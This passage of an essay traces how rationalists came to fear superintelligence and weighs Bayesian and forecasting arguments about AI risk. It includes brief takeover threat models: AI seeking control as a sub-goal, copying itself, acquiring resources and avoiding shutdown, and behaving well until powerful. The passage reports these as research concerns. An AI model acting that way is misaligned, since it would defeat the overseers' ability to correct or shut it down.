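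One commenter objected that nobody can maximise two things at once, so Yudkowsky couldn't serve rationality faithfully while also trying to recruit people for AI. Yudkowsky told him to imagine people who aren't perfect Bayesians and ask when aiming directly at a goal makes them miss it. His answer is reasonable but limited. A perfectly rational fundraiser would talk about the cause all day if that worked best, but real people get bored or suspicious. Another commenter, who had come for the AI material two months earlier, begged Yudkowsky to bring it back.

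Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI to become one of several causes that rationalists would discuss on LessWrong, but that didn't really happen. A later commenter noticed that the site had plenty of individuals with other interests but no organised causes apart from Yudkowsky's institute, even though he had repeatedly said that others were welcome.

### What was he trying to do?

Yudkowsky stated his motive most plainly when he announced the ban. He wrote that he had many ulterior motives for blogging, and that one of the simpler ones was to first "produce rationalists" and then try to recruit some of them. By rationalists he meant people who can "shut up and multiply", his phrase for trusting an expected-utility calculation over a gut feeling. He added that he had to care about the community for its own sake and accept that most of its members would never join him.

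People close to the institute described the plan the same way. In a discussion titled *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, one commenter said Yudkowsky had spent several years on the blogs and a book "in part to recruit". MIRI now describes the blog posts as part of his "field-building efforts".

The plan also produced recruits quickly. Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, reported that 15 members of LessWrong, then only a few months old, had spent that summer in a house in Santa Clara, working through the institute on projects to reduce existential risk. Salamon wrote that working with this group "felt like I was learning to think". These details don't show how many of the 15 had worried about AI before they started reading the Sequences.

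Recruitment was only part of the reason, since Yudkowsky could have recruited people by writing about AI. In 2011 he said that nobody could follow the advanced arguments without the basics. He argued that AI research can't compete for money with a "Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens" unless the audience knows about scope insensitivity (the error in the bird example) and marginal expected utility. He also said that the institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he started explaining these things.

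These basics could help a donor decide that AI deserves money more than kittens do, but the members of SL4 had apparently come to fear AI without them. Vassar told Metz in 2025 that cab drivers and shop workers had responded to the argument more sensibly than educated people, because the workers had a strong intuition that we shouldn't make ourselves extinct. If that is true, the public didn't need a million words on human error to be convinced, though people who could do the research or pay for it may have.

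Yudkowsky may also have just liked the subject. In the same 2009 post, he wrote that if Friendly AI weren't a problem, he would "probably be devoting more or less my entire life to cultivating human rationality", and would have got much further with it. In the preface to *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), the book version of the Sequences, he wrote that he had meant the posts for "helping people solve big, difficult, important problems". He called this a mistake because he had neglected everyday life and hadn't seen that the hard part was practising the skills rather than knowing the theory.

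Some of Yudkowsky's supporters were puzzled. In *A question of rationality*, a reader pointed out that he had worked on designs for Friendly AI until about 2006, discarded most of them, and then spent years blogging and working on a book about rationality. The reader asked how this made sense for someone who thought AI was so important.

The best answer is that Yudkowsky wanted recruits, because he gave that reason in 2003, before there was any success to explain. His complaints about how people reasoned explain why he thought recruits would need so much teaching. These motives are compatible with his enjoying the writing, and I doubt that either would have kept him at it every day for almost two years if he hadn't.

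So Metz's question about rational thinking has an odd answer. Many readers of Overcoming Bias did encounter Bayesian reasoning before AI, because Yudkowsky, who already feared AI, had planned it that way.

### Why not Kurzweil?

Davis thinks Yudkowsky caught on because his philosophy of reasoning seemed credible in Silicon Valley, while Kurzweil's visions of the future sounded like a religion. Davis doubts that charisma made the difference.

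Davis had once reacted to such visions that way himself. In 2005, when he was 17, he wrote in his diary that "Dreams of a technotopia are a lot like religious stories of salvation", only more plausible. He suspects that most educated people start with this reaction and that Yudkowsky had to "back up" and write the Sequences to get them past it. A LessWrong member who had left an IT job to write about Friendly AI also used to find the Singularity rather silly, having read only bits of Kurzweil. He changed his mind when he came across the arguments of Good, Yudkowsky and the philosopher David Chalmers. But he credited their arguments about machines and didn't say that a theory of evidence had won him over.

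The comparison is also unfair to Kurzweil, who was hardly an outcast in Silicon Valley. Google hired him as a director of engineering in 2012. That year Singularity University, which he had co-founded, bought the Singularity Summit from Yudkowsky's institute, and Davis says nobody has heard of the summit since. In 2009 Yudkowsky complained in a comment that "mutant alternate versions" of the Singularity had taken over public attention. He presumably meant Kurzweil's, and he was already wondering whether the institute should change its name.

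Vassar has a less flattering explanation. He told Metz that Kurzweil's predictions had sounded ridiculous and then come true, whereas Yudkowsky's reputation had risen much faster without a similar record. He guessed that apocalyptic warnings do more for a reputation than correct predictions. He may be partly right. Kurzweil told people that a wonderful future was coming whatever they did, which gave them nothing to do. Yudkowsky said they would die unless somebody solved a hard technical problem, which is the kind of problem that clever young people like.

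Davis and Vassar could each be right about different readers. To distinguish between their explanations, we would want accounts written at the time by people who later founded or joined AI companies, saying what they had read and what persuaded them.

### Harry Potter and the workshops

Yudkowsky found a much larger audience by writing fiction. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published in instalments from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015, is about a Harry whose adoptive father is an Oxford professor. In the first chapter, "A Day of Very Low Probability", Harry's parents disagree about whether magic exists, and Harry proposes an experiment to settle it. The story teaches many of the lessons of the Sequences and led readers to LessWrong.

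In a 2013 survey, a quarter of the 1,636 LessWrong readers who replied said they had found the site through the story. It also brought in money. When MIRI asked almost everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first heard of MIRI, four named the story. Nobody seems to have planned this. Yudkowsky wrote the first 63 chapters in his time off from the rationality book. Readers had found drafts of the book unexciting, and he later suspected that the chapters had used up the energy the book needed.

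The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, took over the teaching of reasoning. It grew out of Yudkowsky's institute, and its founders, including Salamon, filed the paperwork in July 2011. Between 2012 and early 2020 it ran about 60 workshops where people practised techniques drawn from psychology and decision theory. According to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a record of a meeting with the charitable funder, Yudkowsky wanted to leave the growth of the community to CFAR as far as possible so that he could go back to theoretical problems. In 2016 CFAR announced that it would concentrate on people working to reduce the danger from AI.

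By about 2012 the institute's supporters were also considering ways to recruit people without teaching them about reasoning or convincing them that AI was dangerous. *Reaching young math/compsci talent* proposes a list of open problems in Friendly AI, so that even people who don't think AI is a serious risk will see "sexy, interesting problems" to work on.

### Did the readers become afraid?

LessWrong's members have surveyed themselves since 2009, when 166 people replied. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the site's most popular writers, ran the early surveys, and other members took over later. The organizers asked respondents which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The table gives the results of the five largest surveys.

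| Survey | Respondents | Engineered pandemic | Unfriendly AI | Also ahead of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 18% | 17% | None |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 23% | 14% | Environmental collapse |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 23% | 14% | Environmental collapse |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 21% | 16% | None |
| 2016 | 3,060 | 23% | 17% | Nuclear war |

Only about 1,600 of the 2016 respondents answered this question, and the percentages for that year are shares of those who did.

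The reports are correct, and engineered pandemics came first all five times. About one member in six or seven chose AI, and that share hardly changed in five years. If LessWrong's members had simply adopted Yudkowsky's beliefs from his essays, most of them should have chosen AI.

But the surveys don't show that members were unconcerned. Someone who gave AI a 20% chance of causing such a disaster and an engineered pandemic 25% would have ticked the pandemic. The question also counts a plague that kills 95% of people, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about a machine that kills everyone. And one in six is probably much higher than the share among the general public in 2011, most of whom had never considered the possibility. All five surveys predate ChatGPT, so members may answer quite differently now. Only 558 people took the 2023 survey.

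Even if every member had chosen AI, we couldn't conclude that the essays had caused their concern. Suppose 100,000 people try the Sequences, 5% of them already worry about AI, and the essays don't change anyone's mind. The essays appeal more to the worried people, so 20% of them stay, compared with 4% of the others. The site now has 1,000 worried members and 3,800 unworried ones. A survey would therefore find that 21% of members worry about AI, about four times the share among the original readers.

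The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because a reader who becomes convinced and leaves to do research may stop answering the site's surveys. Respondents are also volunteers, who are probably keener on the site than readers who don't reply.

Comparing members who have read most of the Sequences with members who have read only a few wouldn't solve this, because people who agree with a writer tend to keep reading him. It would be better to ask the same people about AI before they start reading and again a year later, and better still to choose at random who gets the teaching. CFAR once ran a small randomised trial of its workshops, with about 50 participants, and reported that those who attended became less neurotic and more confident in their own abilities. A larger trial that also measured participants' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, before and after, would give us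 stronger evidence than all the surveys.

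## Does Bayesian reasoning lead people to fear superintelligence?

Many critics of the rationalists think Bayesian reasoning leads people to fear superintelligence, and they count this against the reasoning. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* lists Bayesianism, forecasting and unease about AI among the beliefs that a reader of David Deutsch, a British physicist, may have to give up. If these beliefs do depend on each other, the best forecasters should be among the most afraid, and we can check whether they are. But the critics could be wrong about this connection and still be right that the reasoning is bad.

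### Can anyone predict what people will discover?

Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, told Joe Walker in *Against Bayesianism* that Bayes' theorem is true but that Bayesian epistemology is "just the name of a mistake". He follows Karl Popper, whose work also influenced the extropians' pancritical rationalism. Popper held that people learn by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, and that no amount of evidence makes a theory probable. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) adds that Bayesian updating can't produce new guesses and can only adjust or choose among those someone already has.

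In his example about energy, a forecaster in 1900 could have divided 100% probability among coal, oil, wind and water, but would have left out nuclear power. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and nobody knew it could be a source of useful energy, so the forecaster would have had to discover that first in order to predict it.

Vaden Masrani, who has a doctorate in machine learning, applies the same idea to superintelligence. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, relies on an argument that Popper published in 1957. Its core has three steps:

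1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. We can't predict by scientific methods what we will come to know.
3. We therefore can't predict the future course of human history.

Max Daniel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, objected that climate scientists also make long-range predictions, and that forecasting AI is harder but not different in kind. Masrani replied that climate scientists rely on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasters rely on trends, which eventually stop. For example, a child who grows one foot in the first year and two in the second won't be fifty feet tall at fifty.

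Masrani is right about trends, and much of the case for an early superintelligence does extrapolate from them. But Popper's claim is weaker than Masrani needs, because Popper allowed predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions. The basic argument for concern is a prediction of this kind, about what a very capable machine with the wrong goals would probably do if somebody built one.

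Step 2 also allows someone to predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. In his 2008 essay "Belief in Intelligence", Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't predict Garry Kasparov's moves in a chess game against a weaker grandmaster, but could predict that Kasparov would probably win.

The later history of nuclear energy supports Deutsch less well. In early 1939 nobody knew whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Leo Szilard later recalled that Enrico Fermi called it a remote possibility. When Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi answered that ten per cent isn't remote if we may die of it. Fermi didn't yet know the answer, but he knew enough to estimate a probability, and that estimate was a good reason to do the experiment. So the useful question is whether superintelligence today is more like nuclear power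 in 1900 or in 1939.

Bayesians have a problem with ideas nobody has thought of. They can reserve some probability for "something not on my list", but to update that probability they need to know how likely the evidence would be if an unlisted theory were true. They can't calculate this for a theory they have never seen.

Deutsch also relies on a proof that Popper and David Miller published in the 1980s. They split any theory into a part that follows from the evidence and a remainder, "the theory is true or the evidence is false", and showed that evidence never raises the probability of the remainder. In the disease test from the beginning of this history, a positive result raises the probability of illness from 1% to about 9%. The remainder is "this person is ill or the test is negative", and its probability falls from about 92% before the test to about 9% after a positive result. The arithmetic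 is correct, but the remainder's probability fell mostly because the test wasn't negative, so it's a strange candidate for the part of the theory that goes beyond the evidence. The positive result still gives the doctor good reason to worry more about the patient.

If the future is unpredictable, we can't predict that it will be safe either. Deutsch's confidence comes from arguments about minds. He thinks any machine able to create new explanations would be a person, that people raised in an open society have no inherent tendency to violence, and that humans could use the same hardware to speed up their own thinking. He also thinks forcing a mind to pursue one fixed goal makes it worse at solving unexpected problems, so a paperclip maximiser would be a poor inventor. He concedes that machines able to create explanations "could be very dangerous—exactly as humans are".

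These may be good reasons to doubt the orthogonality thesis and the machine's lead over us. A Bayesian could accept them all and lower his probability of disaster without giving up Bayesian reasoning.

### Numbers without a track record

Rationalists half-jokingly call the probability of an AI catastrophe P(doom). In *Is P(doom) meaningful* (2024), the podcaster Liron Shapira asked Masrani and his co-host Ben Chugg for their estimates. Chugg said any number he gave would vary from day to day, and that he wouldn't defend it or bet on it. Masrani put the fear in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. Shapira then asked whether the next hundred years felt like a solid bridge or a rickety one. Masrani said solid, but admitted he wouldn't have said so on the worst evening of the Cuban missile crisis.

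Masrani therefore does rank dangers, and he changes the ranking when the evidence changes. A Bayesian would say that probabilities are mainly for doing this. But people can be sure that one bridge is safer than another without being able to put a number, such as 3%, on the chance that either will fall.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the most careful version of this criticism in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments restricting people's freedom because of a number that nobody can justify, not to forecasting as an academic activity. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways, and they argue that each fails for existential risk from AI.

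Forecasters can estimate a probability by counting similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents. But human extinction by AI has no similar cases to count. People have suggested comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

They can also calculate from a theory. This works for asteroids, because we have seen thousands of small impacts and know how the size of an asteroid relates to how often one hits us. Nobody has such a theory of technological progress and politics.

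That leaves judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor's most original point is that a good record is almost no evidence of skill with very rare events. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability given and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of a thousand events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, so each forecast adds 0.01², or 0.0001, to the total score, and all thousand add 0.1. Giving a 70% chance to a single event that then happens adds 0.3², or 0.09. A forecaster can therefore exaggerate a thousand rare dangers ten-thousandfold and add little more to the total than one sensible forecast of an ordinary event would.

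Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. We would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would have the better Brier score.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high P(doom) can signal commitment in AI safety circles. These are fair suspicions, but other pressures may lower the estimates. Some researchers have careers and fortunes that depend on AI, and few people like to sound as if they are predicting the end of the world, so unreliable estimates could just as easily be too low.

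Shapira replied to the essay within about a week, calling it "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology" in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024). For a Bayesian, a probability describes what someone knows, so it is always possible to give one. But Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is that such probabilities are badly supported, and the Bayesian argument only answers the claim that they are meaningless. A government can understand what an estimate means and still refuse to act on it because the support is weak.

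Davis gave Metz a similar answer when they argued about comparing AI with a falling brick. He thought Metz was putting AI in a separate realm where the ordinary rules of probability didn't apply, whereas he saw "a continuous gradient between certainties" that included even wild-sounding claims with very low probabilities. In his August email he made the same point about Metz's doubts that trend lines would continue, since they sometimes slow down or stop. Davis called that position tenable, but said it was also an argument about what is probable, so Metz couldn't dismiss the other side merely for having an argument.

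Even on a single scale, we can estimate the risk from a falling brick much better than the risk from AI. Two people who counted deaths from falling masonry would get similar answers, but if they replaced Taylor's assumptions about AI with their own, their estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* illustrates this with a roomful of cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%, which would lead us to doubt them. It also cites the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where we can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where we can't. It recommends replacing P(doom) with testable claims, for example about whether a model that behaves well in one setting will deceive people in another. It points out that governments prepare for pandemics without first agreeing on the probability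 of the next one.

That is good advice about research, but it helps less with deciding how much to spend, because anyone who spends ten times as much on pandemics as on AI is acting roughly as if the money would do more good there. Leaving the number out makes that judgement harder to notice and criticise. But people may trust the number too much if it looks more precise than the judgement behind it.

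### Pascal's mugging

Expected utility reasoning can go wrong even when people estimate the probabilities honestly. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a stranger who asks you for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. He called this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite happiness makes it rational to bet on God.

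If you give the threat a probability of one in 10¹⁵ and the stranger names 10²⁰ victims, the expected loss is 100,000 lives, so you should apparently pay. If you lower the probability, he can simply name more victims. Solomonoff's prior doesn't solve the problem, because a very short program can describe a very large number. The number of victims can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

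Critics say that the case for preventing extinction has the same structure. On Bostrom's figure of 10²³ future people alive at a time, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10¹⁵ is worth 100 million lives, more than almost anything else a person could do. The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines this problem for longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future. In his models, effects become harder to predict the further ahead we look. He found that the case for longtermism looks robust if we simply maximise expected value and accept relying on minuscule probabilities, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on them.

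In *A response to the EA forum*, Masrani goes further and says that the expected value of the future is undefined because the set of possible futures is infinite. But an infinite set of possibilities can have a finite expected value. If you toss a coin until it lands heads, there is no limit to how many tosses you might need, yet the average is two. The problem arises when the stakes grow as fast as the probabilities shrink. If a game pays $2 when the first head comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on, each possibility adds $1 to the expected value, and the total is infinite. Masrani's objection therefore applies to people who put no limit on how valuable a future could be.

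Yudkowsky has denied that his case for working on existential risk multiplies a tiny probability by a huge impact. In 2013 he said that people who can't argue for at least a medium probability shouldn't bother. According to the Cosmos Institute, he now puts the probability at roughly 95% to 100%. Someone that pessimistic doesn't need to count future people in other galaxies to justify concern, because even a 5% chance of killing everyone alive today is an expected loss of about 400 million people.

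The denial is partly right, but the argument involves two probabilities, and only one of them is large. A donor who thinks catastrophe is 50% likely may also think her donation has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it. People who vote or pay for flood defences also have a small chance of making a difference, and we don't usually call them victims of a mugging. But when the chance is small enough, we should ask whether we can estimate it at all.

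### What the theorem leaves open

Bayesian reasoning alone doesn't determine what someone should believe about superintelligence, because the answer depends mostly on the prior. Suppose one person starts with a 0.1% probability of catastrophe and another with 20%, and both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of catastrophe. The first person's odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%, and the second's rise from 1:4 to 10:4, or about 71%. Both applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the second has much more reason to be afraid.

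More evidence would eventually bring their estimates together. After three independent pieces of evidence of that strength, the sceptic would be at about 50% and the worrier above 99%. In practice people also disagree about the likelihood ratios. If a chatbot refuses to help with a crime, one person sees evidence that its makers can control it, while someone who expects a dangerous machine to behave well until it's powerful sees almost no evidence.

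Bayes' theorem does rule out some ways of becoming afraid. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that many people became much more worried when they tried GPT-4. That makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so soon. But a good Bayesian with a low probability of doom shouldn't be able to predict that the next model will frighten him too. If he is sure that his probability will be 9% next year, it should be 9% now. Suppose instead that he is at 5% today and thinks there is an even chance that the next model will impress him and move him to 9%. If it disappoints him, he has to fall to 1%, because the average of the possible results must equal his current probability.

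People who reason explicitly with probabilities have also reached low estimates of the risk. Bates entered *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* in a contest on the risks of AI, where the probabilities under discussion ranged from 7% to 35%. His best estimate of the chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, which he reached by accounting for the uncertainty in each step of the argument.

For example, suppose catastrophe needs two things to happen, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The probability of both is then 0.01%, 0.5%, 0.5% or 25%, depending on which figures are right. The middle value is only 0.5%, so we probably live in a fairly safe world. But the average is about 6.5%, because one case in four is very dangerous. A Bayesian who has to state a single probability should use the average, so he can think the world is probably safe and still have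 good reason to take precautions.

### A Bayesian who wasn't persuaded

Robin Hanson is the best individual test case for whether Bayesian reasoning leads people to fear superintelligence. He had defended Bayesian views of disagreement on the extropian list, founded the blog Overcoming Bias and knew Yudkowsky's arguments as well as anyone. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated those arguments on the blog for weeks. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI that suddenly improves itself from unimpressive to overwhelming.

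Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them in secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He said that at most three such bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

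Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and who led a team that did this for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse the public had seen. Hanson argued that if a small group with a head start could take over the world, Engelbart's should have had a decent chance. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that powerful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should do better.

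Yudkowsky answered that the important factor was how quickly a competitor could use its output to make its next improvement. Engelbart's mouse didn't give him a better brain, whereas an AI that improved its own design would use a better mind to look for the next improvement. Yudkowsky thought this explained why human brains, but not Engelbart, had taken over the planet.

A few days into the debate, in a post called "Setting the Stage", Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that probability theory was a powerful guide. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-built AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability of this below 1% and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. On those figures, their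 odds differed by a factor of at least 11, even though they shared a method and had read each other's work for ten years.

Hanson's arguments look better in some ways than they did then. No small team has taken over in secret, and several large companies have kept pace with one another. But he also expected progress to need a great deal of separately built knowledge, and neural networks trained by fairly simple methods learned much of it from text, which neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted very well.

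If both were ideal Bayesians, they shouldn't have been able to disagree. In 1976 the Israeli mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior can't "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's probability for some claim, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal.

For example, someone picks a number from 1 to 9 at random and gets 1. Anna learns only which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the number, so she knows it's in 1–3. Ben learns only which of the groups 1–4, 5–8 and 9 contains it, so he knows it's in 1–4. Each knows how the other's groups are divided and has to give the probability that the number is 3 or 4.

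1. Anna says 1/3, because only the 3 fits among her three numbers.
2. Ben says 1/2. Anna's answer told him that the number isn't in 7–9, which he knew.
3. Ben's answer tells Anna that the number is at most 4. She already knew that, so she says 1/3 again.
4. Ben now sees that the number can't be 4. If it were, Anna would have started with 4–6, his answer would have left her with only the 4, and she would have said 1. He drops to 1/3.

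They now agree, although neither has told the other anything except a probability. Anna changed Ben's mind by repeating herself.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew the theorem, and Yudkowsky wrote two posts about why they disagreed anyway. They debated again in person in 2011, and Hanson was still writing about it afterwards. At least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed. They may have had different priors, one may have made a mistake, or each may have doubted that the other was reasoning well enough to learn from. The last explanation is the most plausible for any two intelligent people who have argued for years. The Cosmos Institute objects that such conditions don't hold in real disputes about AI, which seems true. The theorem can therefore show that something is wrong in a dispute like theirs, but not who should change his mind.

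### The forecasters

Forecasting tournaments offer a larger sample than Hanson alone. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions, and the other 80 were mostly specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams from their own group, and then in mixed teams. They could win money for persuading others. Since no one can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay a prize, the organisers rewarded people partly for predicting what other forecasters would say.

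Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.25% | Close to 0% |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| 75th percentile | 12% | 1% |

Superforecasters are the closest thing we have to professional users of the rationalists' method. Few of them work through Bayes' theorem by hand, but they estimate the probability of one-off events and revise their estimates often, in small steps. Their median estimate of the risk was about an eighth of the AI experts'. If this habit led people to fear superintelligence, their estimate should have been higher than the experts'. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the forecasting community overlaps with people who already worry about existential risk, which would make the low estimate more surprising.

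The discussions changed few minds, despite the money. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the institute tried to find out why. In 2023 they brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, to work on the question for eight weeks. By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

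The participants looked for questions whose answers would change their minds by 2030. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the two groups expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or one percentage point out of twenty.

The two groups disagreed much less about the long run. The sceptics put the probability of a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Many sceptics evidently expected powerful AI, and even serious trouble from it, but thought the world changes slowly. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. In Bayesian terms, these are differences in priors,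 and eight weeks of argument hardly changed them.

The study was small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the medians don't represent any wider population. It does show that people can understand each other's reasons in detail, reason in probabilities throughout, and still give estimates that differ by more than a factor of a hundred.

By 2025 the institute could check the tournament's short-range forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. The experts did better on these questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate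 across all the subjects the institute could check. The institute found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy and how much existential risk they expected.

These results give less reason to trust the superforecasters on the speed of AI progress. They don't show that 0.38% was too low, since AI could progress quickly without causing human extinction. But anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress should have raised it.

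More recent surveys have mostly been about when powerful AI will arrive. In "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked a panel about machines that outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such machines exist. Assuming they arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In another 2026 report, on the future of AI research, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

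Superforecasters and experts now nearly agree on the date. They disagreed widely about the danger in 2022, and these answers don't show whether they have come to agree on that too.

### Hinton and Bengio

The two most famous converts to the fear of superintelligence, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, spent decades working on neural networks, which learn from examples, and became publicly alarmed only in 2023. Their background suggests that Bayesian reasoning in the rationalists' style is not the main way people come to fear superintelligence.

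Metz reported in the New York Times on 1 May 2023 that Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely. Hinton told him that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. In other interviews that spring, he explained why. He had spent his career assuming that making computers more like brains would make them better. Then he noticed that the largest language models had perhaps a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, but contained far more knowledge than any one person has. He suspected that their way of learning might be better than ours.

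He gave a second reason, which probably only someone who thinks about hardware would stress. Thousands of copies of a digital model can study different things and then combine what they have learned by averaging their connections, which may mean sharing a trillion numbers at once. People have to share knowledge in sentences, which carry perhaps a hundred bits each. He also thought that a machine able to set its own sub-goals would soon discover that gaining more control helps with almost everything.

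That last idea is instrumental convergence, which others had described before Hinton. In 2015 he attended a meeting in London where Bostrom spoke. According to the New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, Hinton said then that less intelligent things have no good record of controlling more intelligent ones, but he did not expect machines more intelligent than people before 2070. So he already accepted much of the argument for danger eight years before he became alarmed, which happened when he began to expect the machines sooner.

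Hinton was familiar with Bayesian ideas too. In the 1990s he helped develop methods for approximating Bayesian learning in neural networks, and his student Radford Neal wrote a thesis on the subject. He knew the mathematics for decades without fearing superintelligence. The performance of actual machines changed his mind, much as surprising results would change the mind of Carlsmith's good Bayesian.

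Hinton has given two estimates of the danger, one of which takes other people's views into account. Davis cites his impression that it is above 50%, while the Cosmos Institute reports 10–20%. The higher figure reflects only his own reasons, and the lower one allows for the fact that other well-informed people are less worried. Hanson had recommended a similar adjustment to the extropians in 1997, and in Hinton's case it made the estimate less frightening.

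Bengio described his change of mind in essays on his website in 2023. In the months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he shortened his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between about 5 and 20 years. He realised that nobody knew how to make such a system reliably trustworthy, and he worried that a single person could give one a harmful goal, such as preserving itself. He also wrote about his children's and grandchild's future, and admitted how hard it had been to accept that his life's work might be dangerous.

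Bengio had come across the arguments earlier, from students and from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, without acting on them. Russell had drawn on Bostrom and Omohundro, so the rationalists and their allies may have influenced Bengio indirectly. Hinton and Bengio also had an institutional connection to the rationalists through the Future of Life Institute, whose 2015 open letter on making AI beneficial they both signed. The institute's founders include Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who credits Yudkowsky's essays with persuading him of the danger. The letter was mild and thousands of people signed it, so signing it is weak evidence of what anyone feared.

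The two men are therefore good evidence that people can come to fear superintelligence without joining the rationalists or adopting their method of reasoning. They are weaker evidence that anyone would have thought of the danger without the rationalists, because by 2023 the arguments had been circulating for years.

Bengio turned to Bayesian methods for a remedy after he had become alarmed. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), he and his colleagues propose a system that assigns probabilities to many theories of the world and blocks an action if a sufficiently plausible theory predicts that it would do harm. Like Russell, he wants the machine's uncertainty to make it cautious.

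Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and once worked in Hinton's laboratory. He saw the same language models as Hinton but wasn't alarmed. He thinks that they won't lead to human-level intelligence, that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers can build safe objectives into whatever comes next. For someone who believes this, a very good chatbot is only weak evidence that superintelligence is near.

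## How do journalists, scholars and members explain the history?

When people who have seen the same evidence disagree as much as Hinton and LeCun do, others naturally ask what else shaped their beliefs. Journalists and scholars who write about the rationalists usually attribute the group's beliefs to religion, ideology or money, while members and their friends usually say the arguments persuaded them.

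These answers don't always compete, because the writers are often explaining different things. One may be explaining why Yudkowsky became afraid around 2002, another why thousands of readers later joined him, and another why companies and billionaires listened. A good explanation of the companies' interest may not explain Yudkowsky's fear at all.

### Is it a religion?

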